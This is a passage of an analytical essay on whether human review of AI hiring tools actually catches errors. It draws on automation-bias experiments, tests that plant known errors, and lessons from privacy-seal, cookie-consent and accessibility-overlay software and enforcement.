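The employer's dashboard would show only the first two rows, which are the same for both reviewers. With no reviewer, there would be 50 wrong decisions. Reviewer A cuts that number to 20, while Reviewer B nearly doubles it.

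*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments made on imperfect evidence. The "signal" here is a wrong output. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from their threshold (how much evidence of a mistake they want before they act). According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple measures of accuracy often mix up the two.

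The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. Reviewer A detects 80 per cent of errors and has a false alarm rate of about 1 per cent, so d′ is 0.84 − (−2.31), or 3.15. Reviewer B has 5 per cent for both rates, so d′ is 0, the score for guessing.

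Real reviewers may fall well short of A. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates videos of teaching, planted errors among the AI's ratings and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55 per cent of the errors that were off by four points, but 29 per cent of those off by two.

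On the hiring tool's 1,000 decisions, a reviewer with those rates would catch 22 of the 50 errors but also override 95 correct decisions, leaving 123 wrong decisions instead of 50. On the theory's standard assumptions, even raising the threshold to the best possible level for this sensitivity would reduce the original 50 errors by less than one, because the reviewer would have to override almost nothing. When errors are rare, a reviewer must be very good at telling them from correct decisions to reduce the total by much.

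However, the total gives every mistake equal weight, and some may be worse than others. If the tool's 50 errors are all wrongful rejections, a good candidate loses the chance of a job when the reviewer misses an error, while a mistaken override gives a weak candidate an interview. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.1 would then do more good than harm if a missed error were more than about four times as bad as a mistaken override. Article 14 of the AI Act also seems to treat missed errors as the greater concern, since automation bias is the only bias it names. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this focus could encourage providers to design systems that push people to override too often, which would harm the deployer and sometimes the people affected.

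### Biased hiring advice

Two large experiments have tested whether people correct an AI that discriminates against some job candidates. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States, who were not selected for recruitment experience. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

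Without AI, participants picking people for high-status jobs chose mostly White candidates 49 per cent of the time. That rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, the researchers found no significant difference between its choices and the participants'. Participants corrected the AI only when its bias was severe, and then only slightly. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions.

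It is unfair to call all of this careless review, because the four main candidates were about equally qualified. No single choice was obviously a mistake, and the discrimination is visible only across many choices. A manager could study every application carefully and still miss it. Software could help by showing selection rates by group, but someone still has to interpret them. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a tool that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, just below the usual warning level, but inviting one more woman would remove the gap.

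The researchers discarded the more plainly careless decisions. They dropped 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent, because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. That makes sense in a study of racial bias, but an employer cannot exclude its managers' careless decisions.

The study's most hopeful result came from having some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with ideas such as high status. Taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by about 13 per cent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result also concerns stereotypes about jobs rather than resistance to the AI's advice.

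The second experiment was run for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done a sums test and played a game about repaying money, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The professionals chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

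One group chose alone. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as the second group followed the fair AI, so the warning does not seem to have made them more sceptical. Professionals who chose alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

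These professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. A dashboard would have shown an override rate of around 45 per cent, high enough to suggest independent judgment. But they were no more likely to disagree with the discriminatory AI than with the fair one, so their overrides gave applicants little protection against discrimination.

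The professionals also had a reason to follow the discriminatory AI. Following either AI's advice would have earned most of them more than their own choices did. The generic hiring model also scored higher for accuracy than the fair one, at 91 against 85 per cent, though the researchers did not check this on separate data. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for people whose job is to pick strong performers, but it did not test reviewers whose employer had told them to look for discrimination and would back them when they found it.

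### Time pressure and experience

The ICO's hiring managers had too many applications and too little time, and an experiment in pathology suggests how that might affect their judgment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

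The AI improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But the researchers found a 7 per cent rate of automation bias, in which an expert who had been right alone then accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. Earlier medical research found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did make the experts rely more on the AI, and their resulting errors were larger. A hurried hiring manager might likewise make worse mistakes, but not more of them.

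Experience helps, but the benefit varies a lot. The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied less on the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that experienced tutors made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time when a bare AI suggestion was wrong, compared with 75.5 per cent for online participants, so both groups would make poor safeguards.

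An earlier study of mammograms found a sharper drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. Few employers would keep a product that was wrong so often, so these figures are a poor guide to normal use. But the order of events is realistic, because a hiring tool that does well in its first week gives the manager a good reason to check less in the second.

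### Explanations and practice

The experiments give only limited support for treating an explanation beside the score as a form of oversight, as vendors often do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that different explanations changed how much people relied on an AI's predictions but not how accurate their decisions were. People relied more on correct predictions than on wrong ones, most clearly when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

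Participants in that study who saw the most persuasive explanations took the longest, although their times varied widely, and their decisions were no better. A logged review time of two seconds is good evidence that the manager did not read the application, but two minutes may only show that the explanation was long or confusing.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) examined the reviewer's threshold. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no AI help. Others had a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A final group had help exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

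Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was present, and this effect was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people with no AI. Knowing more about the task improved participants' sensitivity but did not prevent the recommendation from lowering the amount of evidence they needed. The study measured how well people spotted themes, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, so it supports only the narrower point that two screens can produce similar accuracy but different kinds of error.

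The participants did get better at the task. They had ten practice rounds with feedback on whether they were right, then ten rounds without it. Sensitivity rose in every group, most among those who had explored the evidence without a recommendation. Practice alone may account for some of the improvement, since no group went without feedback.

People who worked without a recommendation also took longer, spending an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given a bare recommendation. If the same ratio held for the hiring manager's 800 applications, the review would take 112 hours instead of 67.

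### What a product can supply

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) point to cases in which operators caught a system's mistakes, but they also find that training and showing the AI's confidence do not consistently help. The experts in *EduPanel* did much better than chance, especially with large errors. They had their own ratings to compare with the AI's, and changed only 21 per cent of them where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. Having their own ratings probably protected them from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant that they gained little when the AI was right.

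*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that can stop a person noticing a problem: a badly designed screen, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. A vendor can do something about most of these, but some depend almost entirely on the employer.

| What reviewers need | What a product can supply | What only the employer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The full application, shown before the score | Permission to contact the candidate or ask a colleague |
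| Practice | Test cases with known answers, and feedback afterwards | Paid time to do them |
| Time | A minimum time per case, or a daily limit on cases | Enough reviewers to keep to the limit |
| Authority | An override button and a field for the reason | A boss who accepts overrides, even when they slow down hiring |
| A reason to look for errors | Results that show how many planted errors each reviewer caught | Targets that reward catching errors as well as speed |

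Gaudeul and colleagues' participants asked for help with two of these. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A vendor could write the guidance, but it would have little effect if the manager's own boss complained about every override.

### From the laboratory to the office

Detection rates from these experiments do not carry over directly to an office. Wilson and colleagues' participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole study, and Benk and Miller's typically took 35. None of them had a hiring target, an impatient boss or several hundred applications left to read. They might do better than a hiring manager because they were fresh and knew researchers were watching, or worse because they had no stake in the outcome and did not know the job. The comparisons between screens or conditions are probably more reliable than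 the rates.

The hiring experiments also used AI that researchers had built or simulated. None of the experiments here tested commercial governance software, or whether typing a reason or completing a record makes a reviewer more careful. They therefore leave open one of the main questions from the theory section, whether paperwork displaces careful review or encourages it. A vendor could answer that fairly easily by turning on its "reason" field for half of a customer's reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half caught.

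### What a test at work would cost

The idea that companies should have to show their oversight works predates the AI Act's final text. Langer and colleagues' paper on testing for compliance cites Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) when describing the experimental end of its range of approaches. Laux and Ruschemeier also cite Green's paper, in a passage on how people and technology interact.

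A basic test at work need not be a research project. An employer could add 50 applications with known scoring errors to the manager's queue and count how many the manager catches. If the manager catches 40, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.11

or about 11 percentage points either way. The true rate is therefore probably between 69 and 91 per cent. That is too wide to show that a manager meets a minimum of 75 per cent, but more than enough to tell Reviewer A from Reviewer B. With only ten planted errors the margin would be about 25 points, and with 200 it would be under 6.

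Reviewing the 50 applications would take the manager just over four hours at five minutes each. If a specialist needed half an hour to write and check each one, that would add 25 hours, though the same cases could be used to test several managers. The employer should also include some decisions that it has carefully checked and found sound, because a manager who overrode everything would catch every planted error. Someone must remove the invented candidates before they take an interview slot from a real applicant.

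Langer and colleagues' objection about expense therefore applies more strongly to a full experiment than to a test like this. A large employer could afford the test, and a vendor could spread the cost of writing cases across its customers. For a firm with 30 employees and a few vacancies a year, 50 planted applications might outnumber the real ones, so a shorter exercise during training would make more sense, even with its wide margin of error.

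The objection that results from one workplace may not apply to another matters less if the test takes place in the employer's own HR department, with the usual deadlines and caseload. But the result would still apply only to those managers and that version of the software, so the employer would have to repeat the test periodically.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Reviewer B's employer could truthfully tick the boxes for training, authority and an override button, so the checklist would not trigger an experiment. Testing a random sample of employers, or those whose decisions affect people most, would be more likely to find B.

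At least one vendor, Kovrr, recommends planting errors to check whether human review is real, and calls this the only direct test of whether anyone is looking. It also recommends checking whether reviewers were right when they disagreed with the AI. This advice goes further than most vendors' public documents, but it does not show that Kovrr's customers run such tests. Kovrr treats an override rate that falls as reviewers gain experience as a sign of automation bias, but the rate would also fall if the tool improved. It also advises against having humans review everything, which may improve attention but would leave some decisions solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance.

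### Who chooses the errors

A detection rate depends heavily on which errors someone plants. The experts in *EduPanel* caught nearly twice as many of the large errors as of the small ones, so an employer that wanted a high rate could plant only absurd mistakes. It could also plant every error among the high-scoring applications. The manager in the ICO's red, amber and green example might then catch every error among the greens without ever opening the reds. An inspector who relies on the rate should choose the errors, or at least see them.

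Even a test run in good faith would miss some of the problems the law covers. Unfair selection is harder to plant as a test error than a misread qualification because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, a provider, a deployer and a court could each measure fairness differently.

Automation bias is even harder to prove after the event. A single bad decision is rarely enough evidence, because a reviewer can agree with a wrong score for many reasons, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions given to reviewers and the time stamps on their decisions. They suggest that testing a company's actual oversight arrangements could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system. The draft European standard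 includes a heading on testing for automation bias, which leaves room for such a requirement, at least for providers.

They also see a risk that providers will try to meet the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias by only displaying a notice. They think a notice is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that a company had failed in its duty. This gives a cautious employer a reason not to test. If its managers catch only 20 per cent of the planted errors, a rejected candidate's lawyer could use the result against it. The New York employers who paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it were in a similar position. An employer that never tests has only its logs, which look the same for Reviewer A and Reviewer B. Regulators could remove the advantage of not testing by requiring the test, or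 by treating employers that report a poor result and act on it more leniently than those that have no result.

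## The record of privacy compliance software

Human oversight products are too new for anyone to know whether customers will demand tests with planted errors. Privacy software has a longer record and developed under similar conditions. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it does not specify what a website should display. Companies feared the fines, and software makers offered to handle consent for them.

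A trade body for privacy professionals profiled 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 a year later, Waldman notes in an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog. One of them, OneTrust, started in 2016 and now has more than 14,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Sought Help From Privacy Vendors. They Still Got Fined* (2025). OneTrust is also among the 13 vendors in Gartner's comparison of AI governance platforms, so an employer could buy proof of human oversight from the same company that runs its cookie banner.

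### Privacy seals

In the late 1990s, TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display once it had certified their privacy practices. A group of companies had founded TRUSTe partly to head off regulation by the FTC. Microsoft and eBay both displayed the seal. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive rules on online privacy.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman (2009) of Harvard Business School (not to be confused with Lauren Edelman) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. For about half a million of the most popular websites, he compared the certifiers' membership lists with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested sites. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded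 every program it found, installed each one on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

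A seal is useful to visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. But 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites. The seal need not have made any site behave worse, since an untrustworthy site has more to gain from a seal than one that visitors already trust. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and an email address entered there received 485 messages a week.

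TRUSTe's certification was fairly easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, examined applicants in more detail. Its certified sites did better, but that result rests on only three bad sites and could be chance. It also did not hold among sites with forms or downloads. BBBOnLine's detailed checks were slow. It had issued just 631 privacy certificates, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

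TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling a site untrustworthy. The objection is fair, since TRUSTe's rules did not forbid most of what SiteAdvisor tested for. Benjamin Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. He replied that visitors took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever its rules. Almost 95 per cent of the certified sites passed, so the finding is that the seal failed to pick out better sites, not that most of its holders were bad.

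The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe over a simpler failing. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting how it certified companies, and the FTC made the order final in March 2015. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10 per cent of the total. Campaigners thought the payment was far too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped, as MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports.

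The FTC could win this case because TRUSTe had promised something that could be counted, so nobody had to judge whether the other 90 per cent of the checks were any good. TRUSTe, since renamed TrustArc, went on to sell consent banners.

### How a default became the usual form of consent

EU law requires websites to get consent before they place cookies they do not strictly need, such as those that track visitors for advertising. Consent management platforms collect this consent for website owners. They emerged in early 2018, just as the GDPR came into force (*Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, 2025). The software checks whether the visitor has already made a choice and, if not, shows a banner. It then records the answer and passes it to the advertising companies whose code runs on the page.

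For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK in September 2019 and collected the consent banners of 680 that used one of five leading platforms. They set three minimum conditions based on European law: visitors had to consent by a clear action such as clicking a button, refusing everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance.

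Only 80 of the 680 sites, or 11.8 per cent, met all three conditions. Half had no "reject all" button, 56 per cent had pre-ticked boxes, and about a third counted actions such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent. True compliance was probably lower, because the researchers did not check the wording, the colour of the buttons or whether the site applied the visitor's choice.

The platforms let website owners change a great deal, but many owners seem to have kept the default settings. The clearest evidence is the number of outside companies for which each banner sought consent. Among the 279 sites using the QuantCast platform, the median and the lower and upper quartiles were all 542 companies, so at least half of these sites listed exactly 542. It is very unlikely that their owners each chose that number independently.

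Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) argue in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* that developers rely heavily on platforms' standard configuration because the platforms present themselves as experts, and that this configuration becomes the de facto standard for everyone. They add that some platforms steer new customers towards less private settings during installation and sell "consent optimization", which includes comparing versions of a banner. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, describes the outcome as standardised but often confusing dialogs that encourage people to click "Accept All".

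Nouwens and colleagues tested the effect of pop-up design by giving 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to websites they visited during normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People went beyond the first page only 7 per cent of the time. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so the size of the effect could differ in other groups. But each person saw both versions, so differences in how much people care about privacy cannot explain the increase.

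Website owners and platforms both gain when more visitors accept, and the visitor has no say in the settings.

### Why reject buttons spread

Banners have improved since then. Dimova and colleagues used archived web pages to reconstruct the banners of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a detectable banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9 per cent in September 2018 to 30.7 per cent in September 2024. They counted a reject option on any page of the banner, a looser test than Nouwens and colleagues used, so these figures do not show how many sites would pass the stricter test today. The archives also missed many banners, so the upward trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

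The share of websites using a consent platform grew from 12 to 40 per cent over the same six years, but Dimova and colleagues do not credit the platforms with the improvements. Reject options followed a similar trend on websites that had built their own banners, and the improvements tended to follow pressure on website owners. At the end of 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for not putting a reject button beside the accept button, and many other French sites added a reject option during the next nine months. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb began complaints against 500 websites that used OneTrust by writing to their owners. By August, 42 per cent of those sites had fixed their problems.

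One of the study's authors works for the CNIL, which may make the paper more likely to credit enforcement. Across countries, the presence of reject buttons correlated strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) and moderately with the number of cases (r = 0.42), but a country that takes privacy seriously might have more of all three. Slovakia's reject-button rate was 43 per cent, although it had no recorded cases or guidelines of its own.

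The platforms may also deserve more credit than they get. In 2024, 55 per cent of Cookiebot's banners and 49 per cent of OneTrust's had a reject option, compared with 27 per cent of banners that websites had built themselves. Better defaults could explain the difference, or website owners who worried about the law might have chosen the best-known platforms. But the platforms can be faulted for continuing to support banners without a reject option. Ending that support would have put one on every customer's banner, and no major platform ever came close to that.

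### Choices that get lost

Even when a reject button works, a website may handle the visitor's data much as before. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, studied this in California, where people can opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. In late 2025 they sent an automated browser to 7,896 popular websites, first without opting out and then using several opt-out methods. One was Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every website a request not to sell or share the visitor's data. Businesses covered by Californian law must honor that request.

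The advertising industry has two standard formats for recording a visitor's choice. Slightly under half of the websites that used either format recorded the browser's signal as an opt-out. In the first round of visits, 83 per cent of advertisers never received a choice in either format.

After an opt-out, 57 to 64 per cent of websites (depending on the method) loaded fewer tracking pixels, the tiny images that let advertisers record a visit. But only 5 to 7 per cent stopped loading them altogether, and around a third loaded as many as before or more. Those websites may not have broken the law, which allows some data sharing under private contracts that researchers cannot see.

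When the researchers opted out through a consent platform's own controls, the opt-out request reached more advertisers than when they used the browser setting, and most of the platforms reduced advertisers' cookies further. Aziz and Wilson conclude that the platforms' controls were the most effective way for Californians to opt out in 2025, though they still left gaps.

### Legal judgments that buyers cannot see

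Waldman's *Outsourcing Privacy* (2021) is about the many decisions that privacy software makes out of sight. In his earlier ProMarket article, he argues that vendors write their own interpretations of privacy law into their products, and that many do so without lawyers or privacy specialists. JLINC Labs had 13 employees, none of them a lawyer, and advertised its product as making it easy to comply with "any data-related legislation". Almost 72 per cent of vendors claimed at some point that their products achieved GDPR compliance in general, but most of the products dealt with at most two or three of its many requirements.

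In Waldman's account, engineers build the parts of the law that they can code, and anxious customers mistake those parts for the whole law. A large company can investigate a vendor, test the product and bargain for changes, but a small one has to accept what it is given. The public cannot examine the vendor's interpretation of the law. Bamberger had made much the same objection to banks' risk software.

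The evidence for this is stronger on what vendors claimed than on what their products did. Waldman did not measure how often the products led customers to break the law. Engineers who follow a regulator's guidance closely may also get the law right without a lawyer's help, and Waldman accepts that outside specialists can do things a start-up cannot. California regulators have since provided some examples of what happens when customers do not check the products.

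### Fined despite the software

In March 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency, which also wrote the state's three-part definition of human involvement, brought its first case under the state's consumer privacy law. The case was against Honda, which paid $632,500. Honda's OneTrust cookie tool let visitors allow all advertising cookies in one step but required two steps to refuse them. Honda had to add a "Reject All" button to match the existing "Allow All", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CPPA Puts the Brakes on Honda’s Data Privacy Practices*. Honda had also demanded too much information from people making privacy requests and lacked the required contracts with advertising companies. Simpson Thacher's *California Regulator Fines Honda $632,500 for Privacy Violations* (2025) calls the fine remarkable because the agency found that the violations had affected fewer than 200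 people.

The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid a $345,178 fine two months later. For 40 days in late 2023, visitors who clicked the link to change their cookie settings saw a banner appear at the side of the screen and immediately disappear. The same fault stopped the website from processing Global Privacy Control signals. The agency said the company would have known about the fault if it had been monitoring its website, but it had relied on outside privacy tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation", as quoted in Privacy Daily's *Menswear Retailer Fine Shows Calif Privacy Agency Looking Beyond Surface Compliance* (2025). The agency's head of enforcement said that businesses using a consent platform were still responsible for complying.

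Healthline, a health information publisher, is the clearest case of a company blaming its supplier. It told the regulator that its compliance vendor had failed to block trackers it was supposed to block, Bloomberg Government reports. Healthline still paid $1.55 million in July 2025.

PlayOn, which sells digital tickets for high school events, paid a $1.1 million fine in February 2026. Its mobile site made people click "Agree" to tracking before they could use tickets they had already bought, according to WilmerHale's *Youth Sports Media Company to Pay $1.10 Million Fine* (2026). PlayOn sent people who wanted to opt out to tools run by advertising industry bodies. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the agency that investigated PlayOn decided that this did not meet the company's own duty to offer an opt-out, and fined it even though it had started fixing the problems before it knew of the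 investigation.

Disney's settlement that month was larger, at $2.75 million, but it concerned opt-outs that did not carry across Disney's own services, and no privacy vendor appears to have been involved. Some of Disney's television apps allegedly offered no working way to opt out, and a law firm's note on the settlement, published on Mondaq, advises companies that a technical limit in another company's platform is no excuse.

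The FTC's endorsement of seals in 1999 fits Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity well. The Californian cases do not, because the state's privacy agency looked at how the products worked and gave companies no credit for buying them. But most of these cases ended in settlements, so no judge has ruled on the agency's approach. Honda did not admit liability, according to ZwillGen's *In its First Settlement, CPPA Settles with Honda Over Alleged Privacy Violations* (2025). A few fines also do not show that the agency would notice a broken banner at a typical company.

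### How much blame the vendors deserve

Vendors can reply that their customers caused several of these failures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that, according to the agency, Honda itself had configured the OneTrust tool to require the extra step. The agency described Todd Snyder's failure as a configuration problem too. A consent tool can also stop working when someone in marketing or web design changes the site, and the vendor may never find out. Todd Snyder would have discovered the problem within a day if it had clicked its own cookie link daily.

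Websites also need software to manage consent. The GDPR requires companies to be able to prove that each person consented, and a site with a million visitors cannot keep those records by hand. Without a common format, the site would have no practical way to tell hundreds of advertisers who had opted out. Aziz and Wilson's results suggest that people who want to opt out are better off when a website has a platform, even a flawed one.

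Vendors decide which configurations their software allows. Nouwens and colleagues found that the set-up menus of popular platforms let customers count a visitor's inaction as consent, even after they had asked the software to check for visitors from the EU, where such consent is invalid. Daniel Goldberg, a privacy lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that some vendors' default settings do not adequately address American law either. A vendor that sells compliance has little excuse for offering unlawful options, even though customers are responsible for choosing them.

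Nouwens and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to place duties on the platforms and allow only lawful designs onto the market. Dimova and colleagues also call for more legal accountability for platforms. Fining customers one at a time gives vendors some reason to improve, because customers may complain or leave. But this is slow, and customers first have to recognise a better product.

### What carries over to human oversight

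Defaults probably influence human oversight of AI too. If website owners accepted a list of 542 companies without changing it, many employers will accept whatever review screen comes with a hiring tool. People seldom opened the second page of a consent pop-up, which is a reason to put the full application on the review screen instead of behind a link. The effect may be weaker for managers, who have more reason to look further than someone trying to read a website, but the ICO's example of managers who barely glanced at candidates marked red suggests that it still exists.

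An inspector could also count the steps, as the agency did in the Honda case. A hiring tool might let the manager accept a score with one click but require three clicks and a typed reason to override it. California's rule on equal steps covers only privacy choices, but this design could discourage overrides in the same way. Requiring a reason for every decision, or for none, would remove the imbalance.

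The agency could give employers the same answer it gave the retailer Todd Snyder. From January 2027 it can ask an employer that claims human involvement how it knows that its managers analyse the output. An employer that points to its software would be making the argument that failed for Todd Snyder. But checking whether managers analyse the output takes more work than clicking a cookie link, because someone has to plant known errors in the queue.

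Cookie enforcement has mostly targeted website owners, but once the AI Act's oversight duties apply, a regulator could act directly against the maker of a hiring tool with a poor review screen.

The biggest difference is that a banner is public. Researchers checked thousands of websites without asking anyone's permission, and noyb found 500 to complain about by the same means. Much of the improvement in banners seems to have come from pressure that depended on this public access. A rejected job candidate sees only an email. A campaign group could send an employer test applications, but a wrongful rejection would not reveal whether the manager had read and misjudged the application or never opened it. To find out, outsiders would need access to the employer's own queue.

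## The record of website accessibility software

Disabled people find out quickly whether a website works for them. A blind customer using a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud, either reaches the checkout or gets stuck. Businesses have a legal duty to keep customers from getting stuck, and software companies offer to meet that duty for them. Their cheapest products are accessibility overlays, scripts they sell as an automatic fix for a website's barriers.

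### A vague law with a detailed yardstick

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 bans discrimination against disabled people but does not mention websites. Courts and regulators have almost universally filled the gap with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), as the lawyer Erica Kramer notes in *FTC Targets Accessibility Overlays* (2025). The guidelines come from the World Wide Web Consortium, a private international standards body, so here too the law's practical meaning came from outside the legislature. But anyone can test a website against WCAG, and there was no comparable test for the complaints procedures that Lauren Edelman studied.

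Version 2.1, the most widely used, has more than 70 "success criteria", according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the overlay maker accessiBe. One is that visitors can do everything with a keyboard alone. Another is that images have a text description, known as alt text, for a screen reader to read aloud. Tables need code that links each cell to its row and column headings.

The criteria have three levels (A, AA and AAA), and most accessibility laws and policies use AA. A website reaches AA only if it meets every relevant criterion at levels A and AA, so a single keyboard trap, such as a search box that keyboard users can enter but not leave, is enough to make it fail.

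### What an automatic scan can find

Software can easily tell whether an image has alt text but has more trouble judging whether the text is right. On one website in the FTC's case, a screen reader would have described a photograph of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A simple scan would pass that image, much as a compliance dashboard passes a reviewer for having a training certificate. The FTC cites the World Wide Web Consortium and the Utah State University institute behind a popular scanner, which both say that no automatic tool can establish compliance on its own.

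Estimates of how much a scan can find vary widely. Perkins Access, an accessibility consultancy, cites an estimate from the research firm Forrester that automation can detect about half of all defects. The American Foundation for the Blind says that automated tools detect only "a very small percentage" of WCAG issues. Both organisations advise against relying on overlays, and neither gives enough detail for a reader to check its estimate.

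They may also be counting different things. Suppose a shop's website has 100 faults. Sixty are images without alt text, which break one criterion, and the other 40 break nine other criteria. A scanner that finds only the missing alt text has found 60 per cent of the faults but only one of the ten broken criteria. Neither figure shows whether a blind customer can buy anything, because one fault that traps the customer at the checkout may do more harm than 60 images without alt text.

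Any estimate will also become outdated as AI improves. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) addresses how to detect navigation failures automatically. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, van de Hoef, Smit and colleagues (2026) are studying whether language models can take over checks that now need a human auditor.

### One line of code

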